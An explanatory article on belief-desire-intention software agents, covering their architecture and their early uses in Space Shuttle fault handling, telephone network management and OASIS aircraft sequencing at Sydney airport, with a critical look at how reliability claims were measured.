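# Belief-desire-intention agents in real-world use: deployments and reliability

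## How a BDI agent works and what counts as deployment

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is a computer program that keeps an explicit record of what it takes to be true, what it is trying to achieve and what it has decided to do. It acts by choosing from procedures that people wrote beforehand. Since the mid-1980s, engineers have tried such agents in spacecraft fault handling, telephone networks, air traffic management, defence simulation, uncrewed aircraft, factories, maintenance and air defence.

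In these jobs, the situation changes while the program is still working out what to do. *BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) uses the example of landing aircraft. The wind can shift while the program calculates a landing order, and again while the aircraft fly to meet their assigned times. Under classical decision theory, the program would recalculate the best action after every such change, which takes time and may produce an answer that is already out of date. A conventional program, once started, runs to the end and may finish a job that no longer makes sense. Rao and Georgeff's solution was to store the current choice as a separate item, the intention, and reconsider it only when something significant changes. The rule for when to reconsider is called commitment.

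### Beliefs, goals, plans and intentions

*Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) describes someone who decides to read a certain book today and must work out how to get it. With a few details added, this example illustrates all the parts of a BDI agent.

Her beliefs are that the bookshop is open and that the library holds a copy, though either may be false by now. Her goal is to have the book today. ("Desire" is a broader term than "goal" because desires may conflict with one another. Descriptions of practical systems mostly use "goal".) She knows two ways of getting a book, buying and borrowing, which make up her plan library. When she decides to buy the book, that plan becomes an intention, along with any smaller plans she needs to carry it out.

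A plan in a BDI agent has a fixed form. Written out, the bookshop plan would look like this:

- Triggering event: a new goal of having the book.
- Condition: the agent believes that the shop is open and has the book in stock.
- Body: get to the shop, find the book, pay for it.

"Get to the shop" is a subgoal of the plan, and the library may hold several plans for it, such as walking or taking the bus. The agent chooses between them only when it reaches that step. Bratman and colleagues thought it useful to leave plans incomplete in this way, because detailed plans for an unforeseeable future are mostly wasted effort. Intentions also narrow later choices. For example, someone who intends to spend all her cash on lunch does not need to consider paying for the book in cash.

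A change of belief can trigger a plan, just as a goal can. *Decision-Making in an Embedded Reasoning System* (Georgeff and Ingrand, 1989) describes this feature in the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS), the first widely applied BDI system. When a warning light comes on, for example, the agent records the fact, and a plan for that warning immediately becomes a candidate, whatever else the agent is doing. The agent therefore uses the same mechanism to pursue goals and to react to unexpected events.

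### The interpreter loop

The part of the program that does the choosing is the interpreter. In Rao and Georgeff's account it repeats one cycle for as long as the agent runs:

1. It reads the queue of events and generates options. The new goal of having the book brings up the bookshop plan and the library plan.
2. It deliberates, which means that it selects some of the options for adoption. Say it selects the bookshop.
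3. It updates the intentions by adding the selected plan to them.
4. It executes one step. If an intention has a single action ready, the agent performs that action and no more: she puts on her coat.
5. It collects whatever happened outside during the cycle and adds it to the queue. A friend has rung to say that the shop closed early.
6. It drops goals that the agent has achieved and intentions that it has completed.
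7. It drops what has become impossible. The bookshop plan goes, and a later pass can take up the library plan.

*BDI Agent Architectures* (De Silva, Meneguzzi and Logan, 2020) surveyed three decades of BDI systems and found that the basic steps had hardly changed. Its own version has four steps: update the events, update the beliefs, select plans, and execute the next step of an intention. The small size of the fourth step matters more than the order. Because the agent checks its events after every action, a long plan cannot stop it from noticing an emergency, though a single slow action can.

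Deliberation is often the least developed part of a BDI agent in practice. De Silva and colleagues report that in many BDI languages, the agent chooses among applicable plans arbitrarily or in the order the programmer wrote them. PRS used a quick fixed rule by default, but programmers could override it with meta-level plans, which act on the agent's own goals and intentions, for instance to decide which task goes first. Georgeff and Ingrand noted that an agent that rarely invokes these plans acts quickly and boldly, while frequent use makes its choices more careful but delays action.

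Rao and Georgeff said that the loop as listed is an idealisation. The logic behind it assumes that an agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs, and no computable procedure can check that. They also rejected the more modest idea of running a theorem prover inside the agent, because a prover may take any length of time to reach an answer, which leaves no upper limit on the time before the agent acts. They thought engineers could still use theorem provers offline to reason about an agent's behaviour.

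The systems they built instead are less expressive in three ways. First, beliefs are limited to plain facts about the present, with no "either/or" and no "if/then". The agent can record that the library holds a copy, but not that either the library or the shop does. This makes look-up fast. PRS finds applicable plans only by matching patterns against its stored facts and goals, without any chain of deduction, and Georgeff and Ingrand relied on this to limit how long selection could take.

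BDI agents typically handle uncertainty poorly. Rao and Georgeff started from the observation that an agent senses only part of its surroundings at any moment, but *Planning in BDI Agents* (Meneguzzi and de Silva, 2015) found that virtually all interpreters of BDI languages assume a fully observable environment. Researchers have since added probabilities to beliefs in several experimental languages. An ordinary BDI agent still accepts sensor readings as true unless a programmer has written explicit plans for questioning them.

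A BDI agent acts by looking up a plan that a person wrote, whereas a classical planning program works out a new sequence of actions and simulates its effects. Lucas and Goss (1999), in *The Potential for Intelligent Software Agents in Defence Simulation*, presented the use of prewritten plans as a way to ensure predictable behaviour under critical conditions. They offered no measurements to support the claim, and Lucas worked for a company that sold BDI software. The argument still has some merit, because an expert can read each plan before the agent runs. It is weaker for the agent as a whole, because plans interleave and call one another, so the number of possible behaviours grows much faster than the number of plans.

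An intention is a stack of plans. The plan for the original goal is at the bottom, with the plan for its subgoal above it, and so on up to the current step, much as an ordinary program keeps track of subroutines. An agent can have several stacks at once, with one running while another waits for a condition, such as a tank's pressure falling below a threshold.

### When a plan fails

Suppose someone goes to the library for a book and finds that another reader has taken it. When a plan fails like this, a BDI agent normally tries another applicable plan for the same goal. It can do so because it stores the goal separately from the plans for achieving it. This failure handling is a large part of the case for using BDI agents.

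PRS tries each applicable plan for a goal once and then drops the goal. Georgeff and Ingrand defended this limit because an agent usually knows too little about the world to tell whether a second attempt at the same plan would succeed, and without that knowledge it could keep retrying forever. They saw that risk in RAP, a contemporary system that kept reinvoking failed tasks. A programmer who knows that a retry makes sense in a particular case can write a meta-level plan that orders one.

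Later systems differ in whether the programmer or the system handles recovery from a failed plan. In Jason, a research language, a plan's failure posts an event, and the programmer writes further plans to respond to it, typically by cleaning up and perhaps posting the goal again. JACK, a commercial platform, automatically looks for an alternative plan. If it finds none, it moves up to the parent goal and tries a different plan there. De Silva and colleagues point out another design choice, which a buyer could easily miss. Some systems can list the applicable alternatives when the goal first arises and save the list, while others check the conditions again after the failure, when the situation may be quite different.

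When a BDI agent's plan fails and it tries another, it does not automatically undo the actions it has already taken. A program that searches for a plan before acting can discard a bad option with no effect on the world, but a BDI agent may already have vented a fuel tank. The second plan has to start from the state the first one left, which the person who wrote the second plan may not have anticipated.

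### From a theory of intention to working software

The idea came from the philosopher Bratman (1987), who in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* treated intentions as elements of partial plans that shape a person's later reasoning. In the mid-1980s, Michael Georgeff and Amy Lansky's work on such agents at SRI International, a research institute in California, led to PRS, which was written in LISP. In the 1990s, the Australian Artificial Intelligence Institute in Melbourne, where Georgeff and Anand Rao worked, produced a C++ successor called dMARS, while Félix Ingrand developed a parallel version, C-PRS, in France. Agent Oriented Software, also of Melbourne, then released JACK, a commercial product in Java. Universities meanwhile developed research languages, including AgentSpeak(L), Jason, Jadex, 3APL, 2APL, GOAL and CAN.

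These languages define goals differently, which affects how their agents behave. JACK and Jason treat a goal as a task to perform, while GOAL and 2APL treat it as a state to bring about. If a neighbour lends her the book, a GOAL or 2APL agent detects that its goal has been met and stops. A JACK or Jason agent would still go to the shop unless its programmer had provided for the case.

The lineage also involves a small group of people. Andrew Lucas helped build the OASIS air traffic system and later wrote about it while at the company that sold JACK. Georgeff co-wrote both the theory and the reports on its applications. Builders therefore wrote much of the early evidence on these systems, which is a reason to check who measured each result.

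### Grades of deployment

This literature uses "application" broadly. In 1995, Rao and Georgeff counted shuttle diagnosis, telephone network management and air traffic management among the "large-scale applications" of PRS and dMARS. In 1999, Lucas and Goss listed the same three as a demonstrator and two prototypes. The grades below are meant to make cases easier to compare and are not a standard in the field.

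| Grade | Where the inputs come from | What becomes of the outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory simulator | A simulation that the developers made for the test | They change only the simulation |
| High-fidelity simulator | A simulator detailed enough for the operating organisation's own work | They change only the simulation |
| Parallel trial | Live data from the real operation | Evaluators study them; nobody acts on them |
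| Operational advice to people | Live data | Staff see them and decide what to do |
| Operational action | Live data | They take effect without a person approving each one |

Two early cases show how the grades apply. In *Monitoring and Control of Spacecraft Systems Using Procedural Reasoning*, Georgeff and Ingrand tested PRS on a simulator they had built for the purpose and left the more sophisticated simulator at NASA's Johnson Space Center for later, so their test falls in the laboratory grade. In 1995, OASIS was receiving live radar data at Sydney airport in what Rao and Georgeff called "parallel evaluation trials", which puts it two grades higher.

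Moving from a parallel trial to operational advice is a big step because the traffic changes once controllers follow the agent. A trial can show that the agent's landing order resembles the controllers' own, but not what happens when they act on its advice. Defence simulation fits the scale badly because the simulation is itself the product, and analysts rely on its results. Such a system stays in the simulator grades however heavily an organisation uses it, so its actual use needs to be described separately.

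A grade alone gives little information about a system. To compare systems fairly, readers also need to know who had the authority to act, what was measured, who measured it, and what happened to the system afterwards.

### Four meanings of reliability

Engineers who call a BDI agent reliable may mean that it notices events in time. Reaction time is how long the agent takes to notice an event, and response time is how long it takes to notice the event and finish everything it does about it. Georgeff and Ingrand proved an upper limit on PRS's reaction time, provided that events did not arrive too fast. An operator with a leaking tank cares about response time, which is harder to bound because it depends on the plans that people add and on what else the agent is doing.

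They may instead mean that the agent chooses the right plan. This depends on how well the plan library is written and whether the agent's beliefs are true, and a speed guarantee does not ensure it. An agent can follow its selection rules exactly and still shut the wrong valve because a sensor has stuck. The natural evidence is a comparison with expert judgement across many varied situations, including some that the plan writers did not anticipate.

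Recovery after a failed plan is another separate property. Testing it requires making plans fail on purpose partway through, after they have already changed something.

Or they may mean that the system stays in service for months, survives changes to the equipment around it, and still has someone to maintain its plans after the original team has left. Only time in use can show this, and even a good laboratory demonstration is almost no evidence of it.

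Published claims about reliability often shift between these meanings. Rao and Georgeff wrote that their approach leads to "a reliable system" because users need not do error-prone low-level programming. That claim is about how many mistakes get into the code, and they gave no failure rate. Georgeff and Ingrand reported that PRS, in its shuttle tests, met every item on a published list of criteria for real-time reasoning systems, including guaranteed response and continuous operation. In the same paper, they wrote that critical research problems remained before the system would be "reliable enough for use in actual space operations".

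## Fault handling for the Space Shuttle and telephone networks, 1986 to 1992

The space shuttle turned in orbit by firing small jets, which together with their tanks and valves made up its Reaction Control System. Ingrand and Georgeff (1990) report in *Managing Deliberation and Reasoning in Real-Time AI Systems* that at least four mission controllers monitored this system continuously during a normal flight.

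In May 1984, SRI began a project for NASA's Ames Research Center to automate part of that work. Georgeff and Lansky (1985) gave staffing as the reason in *Development of an Expert System for Representing Procedural Knowledge*. Fault handling already took up a great deal of crew time and ground support, and NASA planned to fly more often. They thought the agency could not sustain that effort on every flight.

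### The malfunction manual

Astronauts handled faults by following written procedures, which resembled flowcharts in heavily abbreviated English. One procedure covered a jet whose circuit showed a firing signal when nobody had commanded it to fire. The crew first closed the valve that fed the affected group of jets, then turned to another page to find out what had gone wrong.

Georgeff and Lansky found that much of the knowledge lay in the order of the steps. The crew made the system safe before diagnosing it, and took the safety steps in an order that preserved evidence about the cause. The meaning of a test result could also depend on which page had led the crew to the test. If a jet responded normally to a test firing, they drew one conclusion after the page on failed jets and another after the page on failed self-tests.

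Conventional programs suited this material poorly because their code fixes the order of execution, so they cannot easily break off when something more urgent happens. The expert systems of the 1980s could explain their reasoning and take in new knowledge piece by piece, but most were weak at sequences of tests and actions. The manual's procedures already looked like plans, since some served a goal, such as isolating a leak, and others applied whenever a certain condition arose. *A System For Reasoning In Dynamic Domains*, a 1986 technical note by Georgeff and Lansky, described a program that could use its procedures in both ways.

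The manual also had gaps. Georgeff and Lansky estimated that it had no appropriate procedure in about 10 to 20 percent of cases. Controllers, engineers and astronauts then had to devise tests from first principles, and much of that reasoning was beyond any automatic system of the time. An agent whose plan library comes from the manual has the same gaps. When it meets one, it may find no applicable plan, or it may find one whose conditions happen to match a fault that the plan's writer never considered. The second outcome is worse, because the agent carries on as if the plan were appropriate.

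### Two agents and an astronaut

The Reaction Control System had three modules, one at the front of the shuttle and two at the back. Each module had a tank of fuel and a tank of oxidiser, and helium pushed both liquids towards the jets. The helium started at about 3,000 pounds per square inch (psi), and a regulator reduced the pressure to about 245 psi before the helium reached a propellant tank. Each propellant tank had two parallel helium lines, A and B, so the crew could switch to one if the other failed.

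Georgeff and Ingrand ran two copies of PRS for this application, each with its own beliefs, goals and plans. One, called RCS, held the malfunction procedures in much the same form as the manuals. The other, called INTERFACE, handled the sensors, valve switches and position indicators. RCS worked only with pressures and valve positions. When it needed a pressure, it sent a message to INTERFACE, which worked out the answer from the available sensors. This division kept instrument checks out of the malfunction procedures and made the plans easier to read.

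INTERFACE sent the astronaut a request to set a switch, then monitored the valve's indicator for confirmation. If none came within a set time, it reported a failure to RCS. Neither agent moved a valve itself, so the crew kept physical control and could ignore a request.

The tests did not show how well this arrangement would work. A simulator replaced the shuttle and responded to the switch positions that INTERFACE requested, so the tests did not measure how often a busy astronaut would miss a request or carry out a wrong one. Georgeff and Ingrand wanted a finished system to explain its proposals in terms familiar to astronauts and to display the readings behind them. This would have helped the crew catch errors, but Georgeff and Ingrand reported no trial of the explanations.

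Closing a valve took about two seconds. During that time, the valve's indicator first disagreed with the switch and then showed a "barberpole" pattern, and either sign could also mean a jammed valve. INTERFACE therefore held three intentions at once: to complete the request, to check the disagreement and to check the barberpole. Both checks paused to give the valve time to finish moving. If the barberpole was still there after ten seconds, the astronaut or a mission controller received a warning. If the valve had moved normally, the check ended.

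### A sensor stuck at 170 psi

Two sensors measured the pressure in the oxidiser tank. In one of Georgeff and Ingrand's cases, the tank was at its normal 245 psi, but one sensor had jammed at 170. The low reading set off an alarm, and RCS requested the pressure from INTERFACE to check whether the alarm was genuine.

Meanwhile, INTERFACE had detected that the two sensors disagreed. It could now answer the request or investigate the sensors. Answering first would have given RCS a pressure that was wrong by almost 40 psi, because the plan for reporting a pressure averaged the two readings, 170 and 245 psi, to get about 207.

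A meta-level plan prevented this. On each cycle, the PRS interpreter lists the applicable plans and stores the list as a belief. If the list has more than one entry, the meta-level plan runs and puts every plan marked as a "safety handler" first. Georgeff and Ingrand had marked the plan for investigating suspect sensors this way, so INTERFACE ran it before answering RCS. INTERFACE waited a few seconds in case the disagreement was momentary, found that the reading of 170 was outside the normal limits, and stopped using that sensor. It then reported 245 psi, and RCS concluded that the alarm was false.

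The shuttle's computers relied on the bad sensor to detect excess pressure. Another plan, based on one of NASA's flight rules, therefore recorded that the shuttle had lost its overpressure protection until the sensor worked again.

The method depends on people marking the right plans. Ingrand and Georgeff wrote that if no meta-level plan settles a choice, the interpreter picks an applicable plan at random, so an unmarked safety plan would get no special treatment. The rule as described also doesn't rank safety handlers when there are several, which could matter in a serious emergency. Georgeff and Ingrand claimed only that this simple scheme had been enough for the examples they considered.

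The sensor check could fail because it assumed that a reading outside the normal limits was false. If one sensor jammed at 245 while the pressure really fell to 170, the working sensor would be the one outside the limits, so INTERFACE would discard the true reading and report a healthy tank. Astronauts and controllers used the same rule, so the agent was no worse than the standard procedure. A person might still become suspicious for some other reason, but the agent would need a plan that specified what to look for. INTERFACE had more sophisticated plans that compared upstream and downstream readings, but it used them for sensors that had no partner.

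### Regulators and leaks

RCS takes more steps to handle a failed regulator. In the published example, the regulator on line A fails and the pressure rises above 300 psi, which sets off alarms. RCS sends INTERFACE a request to confirm the pressure, and INTERFACE checks the sensors before replying. RCS then adopts two subgoals, to close the valves on lines A and B. The valve on line B is already closed, so PRS treats that subgoal as achieved and sends no request. After the astronaut closes the valve on line A, RCS requests that line B be opened.

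The step that returns the valve on line B to computer control has to wait, because the computers would shut the valve again while the pressure was above 300 psi. RCS suspends this intention and continues with other work. When INTERFACE reports that the pressure has fallen, RCS resumes the intention and the astronaut moves the switch.

For a leak, RCS first prompts the astronauts to close all the valves in the leaking module, which divides it into sealed sections. The section whose pressure keeps falling contains the leak. In the malfunction procedures that Georgeff and Lansky reproduced, if one manifold (a pipe that feeds a group of jets) is losing pressure, the crew leaves it closed and returns everything else to normal. If the helium tank is losing pressure, they call mission control. Some branches of the manual therefore left the decision to people on the ground, and an agent that followed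 the manual faithfully would have stopped there too.

### How quickly PRS noticed events

Putting the sensor check first helps only if INTERFACE detects the disagreement before it sends its answer. This is one reason the builders wanted a limit on reaction time.

PRS cannot detect events during a primitive action, a single step that the interpreter does not interrupt. In the worst case, an event arrives just as PRS begins its longest primitive action, which takes p seconds. Other events may arrive during the delay, at up to n per second, and the interpreter takes up to t seconds to find the applicable plans for each one.

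Call the longest possible delay D. At most nD events can arrive during that time, and finding plans for them takes nDt seconds. The delay is therefore the action plus the plan selection:

D = p + nDt

Moving the terms that contain D to one side gives D(1 − nt) = p, and so:

D = p / (1 − nt)

The quantity nt is the share of the agent's time spent matching events to plans, and it must be below 1. At 1 or above, events arrive at least as fast as the agent can process them, and the formula gives no limit.

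As an example, let p be 1 second, which Ingrand and Georgeff found a satisfactory maximum for the shuttle application, and let t be 0.1 seconds. At 5 events a second, nt is 0.5 and the longest delay is 1 / 0.5, or 2 seconds. At 9 events a second, nt is 0.9 and the longest delay is 1 / 0.1, or 10 seconds, which is five times as long for less than twice the event rate. At 10 events a second, nt is 1 and the delay has no limit.

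Programmers can reduce p by splitting long actions into shorter ones. Halving p halves the delay, but it does not help an agent that is already receiving too many events. That agent needs faster plan selection or fewer events. The guarantee is therefore weakest when a serious failure sets off many alarms at once, so engineers should base n on the worst burst they expect rather than an average day. The proof also covers only events that can trigger a plan, and an agent will not respond to an event for which nobody has written a plan, however fast it runs.

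The limit on reaction time still holds when PRS uses meta-level plans. PRS executes them one step at a time, like any other plan, so it can detect a new alarm while it is still selecting a response to an old one. Ingrand and Georgeff contrasted this with blackboard systems, in which several specialised modules work on a shared store of data. The blackboard systems of the time could not interrupt an action once it had started, so a long action could delay everything else.

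The main alternative was to work out every response in advance and build it into the program, so that the program had nothing to deliberate about when an alarm came. Ingrand and Georgeff accepted that this was very likely the best approach for some applications, but they doubted that anyone could do it for a domain that needs complex responses to many different patterns of events.

### Why response time has no general limit

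The formula does not cover response time. Once PRS has detected an event, it may have to choose between several plans and decide whether to suspend its current work. A meta-level plan that makes these choices can take any length of time. The chosen plan may then have to wait for something outside the program. In the regulator case, RCS waits for the pressure to fall and for an astronaut to move a switch, and a proof about the interpreter cannot put a limit on either wait.

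Ingrand and Georgeff suggested two ways to limit the time a particular application takes to decide on a response. Programmers can require every decision procedure to finish within a fixed time, which they thought adequate for many domains. Or programmers can write a meta-level plan that acts as a scheduler, interrupting all other tasks within a fixed time and starting the best available response based on whatever partial conclusions the interrupted decisions had reached. Limiting the total response time also requires the response plan to finish in a known time, which someone has to check again whenever the plan changes.

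Commitment also saved PRS time, since the agent normally kept to its chosen way of achieving a goal until that failed, even if a better one had become available. Georgeff and Ingrand accepted this drawback because they expected the original choice to usually be right, but they gave no figures on how often it was right in the shuttle application.

### The six-minute test

Ingrand and Georgeff timed the system on a Sun workstation with three faults they considered representative of problems in the Reaction Control System: a failed pressure sensor, a regulator failure with both regulators open, and a leaking manifold. The set took about six minutes to run.

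The delay before an agent noticed an event usually averaged a few sixtieths of a second, and the longest was under one second. Both agents had spare processing time, with INTERFACE busy for minutes of the test and RCS for only seconds. The builders said the application could run three times faster than real time on the same machine. The margin was probably larger, because they had not optimised the code and the timing probes slowed it down.

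However, the two agents shared the workstation. When both were ready to run, one had to wait, and Ingrand and Georgeff attributed the longest delays they recorded to these waits. The formula doesn't include them, so an engineer who relied on it would have to give the agent its own processor or add the waiting time separately.

They found the response times "very difficult to interpret", because many of the procedures spent most of their time waiting for a pressure to change or an astronaut to act. They reported that mission controllers had evaluated PRS, and that it carried out its procedures much faster than an astronaut or controller could, but they gave no figures for the comparison. The controllers' evaluation is the closest thing to outside evidence in the shuttle work, but it is known only from the builders' own report.

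This test measured speed. Ingrand and Georgeff wrote that the system could detect and recover from most of the possible malfunctions of the Reaction Control System, but they did not report how many they had tried or how often the diagnosis was correct. They also did not describe a case in which a plan failed halfway and PRS had to try another. The test is good evidence that PRS could promptly notice events in a small set of familiar faults. It gives little evidence of whether PRS could identify the right valve, handle an unfamiliar fault or recover when a plan failed partway.

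The builders claimed "guaranteed response" but also wrote that no such guarantee is possible in general. In the shuttle application, meta-level plans ran the most important procedures first, so the most urgent problem got the shortest response time, but nobody proved an upper limit on that time.

Georgeff and Ingrand's broader claim, that their system met every item on the published list of real-time criteria, is easier to reconcile with their warning that research problems remained. The list consists of capabilities, such as handling interruptions and noisy data, which a successful demonstration can show. NASA would also have needed to know how often the program failed. Georgeff and Ingrand did not identify the remaining problems, though their 1989 paper contains a hint. They called the shuttle system's way of choosing between plans "quite a weak form of planning" and expected it to become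 more reliable with more complex meta-level plans that took account of time, costs and benefits.

### Johnson Space Center and the Discovery claim

The next step was to test PRS on NASA's simulators at Johnson Space Center in Houston. Georgeff and Ingrand (1990), in a paper that NASA's archive dates to March, described these tests as future work and were still extending the system to cover all the malfunction procedures and flight rules for the Reaction Control System. In their workshop paper of the same year, Ingrand and Georgeff wrote that the system was "currently under testing" at Johnson. Testing may have started between the two papers, but neither paper contains results.

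Johnson also planned to try PRS on the shuttle's robot arm. In *Reaction control system/remote manipulator system automation*, Hiers (1990) outlined a project to encode the arm's malfunction procedures as PRS plans and build a display for the crew. The team would then connect PRS to a high-fidelity simulation of the shuttle in orbit and test it on various arm faults. NASA wanted to know whether PRS suited real-time shuttle work and might be useful on the planned Space Station Freedom.

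This would have been a stronger test than the one in the laboratory, because the simulator belonged to the organisation that flew the shuttle and one of its engineers was leading the evaluation. However, Hiers described only plans, and the project's outcome has not been traced.

The PRS project's own papers report tests only on a simulator, and in 1999 Lucas and Goss still ranked none of the early PRS applications above a prototype. General accounts of PRS nevertheless often state that a version of it monitored the Reaction Control System of the shuttle Discovery. Somebody may have run PRS on the ground with data from a Discovery flight, which later writers then described as a deployment, but this is a guess. Agent software did eventually enter service in Mission Control, as part of a different and much later system.

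### Telephone networks and surveillance aircraft

PRS was also applied to Telecom Australia's telephone network, to diagnose and control failures and overloads. *An architecture for real-time reasoning and system control* (Ingrand, Georgeff and Rao, 1992) presents this application alongside the shuttle one. IndiaAI's *Understanding procedural reasoning systems in AI* gives the application's full name as the Interactive Real-time Telecommunications Network Management System.

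Handling faults in a telephone network is much like handling them on the shuttle. When an exchange or a major line fails, calls move to other routes and may overload them, so a single fault can produce alarms in many places. Staff have to contain the damage while they look for the cause. The system is also most likely to exceed its limit on reaction time during such bursts of alarms, so measurements from a busy network would have been more informative than the six-minute shuttle test.

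No such measurements have come to light, and the rest of the record is almost as thin:

| Application | Grade reached | Authority to act | What was measured | Who measured it | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle jets | Laboratory simulator | Astronauts, who would move the switches | Delays and workload over three faults | The builders | Tests at Johnson planned and perhaps begun; no evidence of flight use |
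| Shuttle robot arm | High-fidelity simulator planned | Not found | No results found | NASA Johnson was to run the tests | Not found |
| Telecom Australia network | No more than a prototype by 1999; exact grade not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Surveillance aircraft | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |

The most serious gap in the information about the telephone case is how much authority PRS had. "Controlling" an overload could mean that PRS rerouted calls itself or that it recommended changes to staff. The word "Interactive" in the name suggests that staff were involved, but does not show who made the final decision. If PRS acted on live traffic without approval, it reached the highest grade of deployment years before most other BDI agents. This is unlikely, because Lucas and Goss describe the system as no more than a prototype.

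Ingrand, Georgeff and Rao were also more restrained in 1992 than Georgeff and Ingrand had been about the shuttle. They claimed in the abstract of *An architecture for real-time reasoning and system control* that the two applications showed PRS meeting "many of the critical requirements" for real-time fault handling. They may have had different requirements in mind, so the change in wording is not necessarily a retreat from the earlier claim.

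The surveillance-aircraft work is even harder to assess. Ingrand and colleagues listed "system control for a surveillance aircraft" among the applications of PRS, and Georgeff and Ingrand had included "threat assessment" in a similar list in 1989. The aircraft application appears to have concerned the equipment on board, while threat assessment usually means judging which detected objects are dangerous. The two entries may or may not refer to the same project. Neither comes with a description of what PRS was allowed to do or how well it did it, so they show only that engineers tried PRS in these areas.

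## Sequencing aircraft at Sydney airport, 1991 to 1996

The record is much fuller for OASIS (Optimal Aircraft Sequencing using Intelligent Scheduling), an air traffic system that the Australian Artificial Intelligence Institute built for Sydney airport. OASIS worked out the order in which arriving aircraft should land and how each one could reach the runway on time. The Civil Aviation Authority, which ran Australia's air traffic control, paid part of the cost and assigned two of its staff to the development team. The Institute intended the system for real use. According to Australian Aviation's *Artificial Intelligence To Aid Airport Traffic Flow*, the plan in 1991 was for Sydney's controllers to get it first, and an opposition spokesman had already asked about it in the federal parliament.

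### The Flow Director's job

*The OASIS Air Traffic Management System* (Ljungberg and Lucas, 1992) describes how a controller called the Flow Director sequenced arriving aircraft by hand at Australia's major airports. When an aircraft first appeared on radar, the Flow Director estimated when it could land, fitted it into the landing order and gave it a landing time. This usually happened before the aircraft was within 120 nautical miles of the airport, or about 20 minutes from touchdown. To make the aircraft meet its time, the Flow Director asked the pilot to change speed, fly a longer or shorter path, or circle in a holding pattern. If the aircraft still looked likely to miss its time, the Flow Director issued new instructions or changed the order.

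The difficulty varied with the weather and the runways in use. In good conditions, up to 60 aircraft an hour could land at Sydney on two intersecting runways, but some other runway combinations allowed only 12.

Other controllers kept the aircraft safely apart, so a poor landing order proposed by OASIS would mainly have wasted time and fuel. But Ljungberg and Lucas point out that the landing order and the Flow Director's instructions directly affect the spacing between aircraft, so a bad order would also have left the other controllers with more conflicts to resolve.

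### One agent for each aircraft

OASIS ran a separate BDI agent for every arriving aircraft, including aircraft that radar had not yet detected but whose flight plans showed that they were coming. Five more agents did the work that concerned all the aircraft together:

- The sequencer chose the landing order and the landing times.
- The wind model estimated the winds that aircraft would meet.
- The trajectory checker verified that proposed instructions would not bring aircraft closer together than the rules allowed.
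- The coordinator managed the tasks of the other agents.
- The user interface handled all communication with the Flow Director.

Rao and Georgeff report that up to 70 or 80 agents ran at once by 1995. In the 1992 version, each agent had its own beliefs, goals and plans and ran on PRS, which the builders were about to replace with its C++ successor. No agent could read or change another's beliefs, so it had to send a message and wait for an answer. The design assumed that every message would arrive but set no limit on how long the recipient could take to process it. The PRS guarantee on reaction time therefore did not cover corrections that required several agents to coordinate.

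Ljungberg and Lucas called the design "inherently robust" because one aircraft's agent could fail without stopping the others. That is plausible for the aircraft agents, but the sequencer and the user interface had no duplicates, and losing either would have affected every aircraft. The builders reported no test in which they shut down an agent.

### One aircraft's arrival

An aircraft's agent began by predicting when the aircraft would land. It used a profile of the typical speed and altitude for that type of aircraft at each distance from the airport, and it got the winds along the route from the wind model. It repeated the calculation for the aircraft's maximum and minimum speeds to find the earliest and latest times the aircraft could land. The sequencer then picked a landing time within that range.

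In Ljungberg and Lucas's example, an aircraft would land at 01:02 if nobody intervened, but the sequencer assigns it 01:08, so it must lose six minutes. Its agent offers the Flow Director the choice of slowing the aircraft from 300 to 230 knots or holding it over a radio beacon until 00:57. The agent adopts the matching plan as its intention only after the Flow Director has chosen and the pilot has received the instruction.

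The Flow Director could also ignore both options and issue a different instruction, so OASIS had no authority over the aircraft, but its programmers influenced what the Flow Director saw. The agents proposed speeds in steps of 10 knots, followed the airport's noise rules and avoided slowing an aircraft that had just been told to speed up. Rao and Georgeff say the plans included only the most fuel-efficient flight paths, so a Flow Director who wanted a less efficient one would have had to work it out without the system's help.

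Once the aircraft was on its way, its agent compared its progress with the prediction. Ljungberg and Lucas published the plan for this, which is short enough to give in full:

- Triggering event: the aircraft has arrived at a checkpoint.
- Condition: the agent has an estimated arrival time for that checkpoint and a limit on the acceptable error.
- Body: subtract the estimated time from the actual time. If the result is within the limit, stop. If it is over the limit, construct a new plan for the aircraft.

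As printed, this plan catches only late aircraft. For an early aircraft the result is negative, and so always below the limit, even though the aircraft may be catching up with the one in front. The printed version may have been simplified for publication, or another plan may have dealt with early arrivals. An advantage of short written plans is that a reader can find a gap like this in a minute.

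In one example of the corrections, three Boeing 737s approach a single runway where landings must be at least three minutes apart. Two come from the south (S1 and S2) and one from the north (N), and all would normally descend at 300 knots.

| Aircraft | Landing time if left alone | Assigned landing time | Speed that achieves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 01:01 | 01:00 | 320 knots |
| N | 01:02 | 01:03 | 280 knots |
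| S2 | 01:03 | 01:06 | 260 knots |

If S1 landed at 01:01, the other two would have to land at 01:04 and 01:07, for a total delay of six minutes. Speeding S1 up by one minute lets each of the others land a minute sooner, which reduces the total delay to four minutes.

N then passes the radio beacon a minute late. Its agent cancels the slowdown and returns the aircraft to 300 knots, so it still lands at 01:03. If N had lost too much time to recover this way, its agent would have had to ask the sequencer for a new landing time, and S2 would also have had to move back to keep the three-minute gap. Because each agent first tried to recover its own aircraft's lost time, small delays did not spread through the queue.

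An agent also had to determine why its aircraft was late. Radar showed whether the aircraft had left its planned path or altitude, but not whether the pilot was flying too slowly or the headwind was stronger than expected, because both have the same effect on a single aircraft. The agents therefore sent their observations to the wind model, which compared several aircraft in the same area. If all the aircraft were late, the wind estimate was probably wrong, and correcting it improved the predictions for the aircraft behind them.

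### A search that can stop early

The sequencer could not examine every possible landing order, because there were far too many. Ten aircraft can land in more than 3.6 million orders. The order matters because the required gap between two aircraft depends on which one follows the other. For example, a light aircraft needs extra room behind a heavy one to avoid its turbulence.

Suppose the gap between landings is three minutes when a light aircraft follows a heavy one and two minutes otherwise. Landing two heavy and two light aircraft alternately, starting with a heavy one, takes 3 + 2 + 3 = 8 minutes. Landing both light aircraft first takes 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 minutes. The sequencer also had to keep within each aircraft's range of speeds, its remaining fuel and the capacity of the runways.

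The sequencer used a version of A*, a standard search method that extends the most promising partial solutions first. It aimed to minimise a measure such as total delay, with more weight on higher-priority aircraft. Because traffic kept moving during the search, the Flow Director might need an answer before the search was complete. In that case the sequencer returned the best sequence it had found so far, and any aircraft left out went to the end of the queue, first come, first served.

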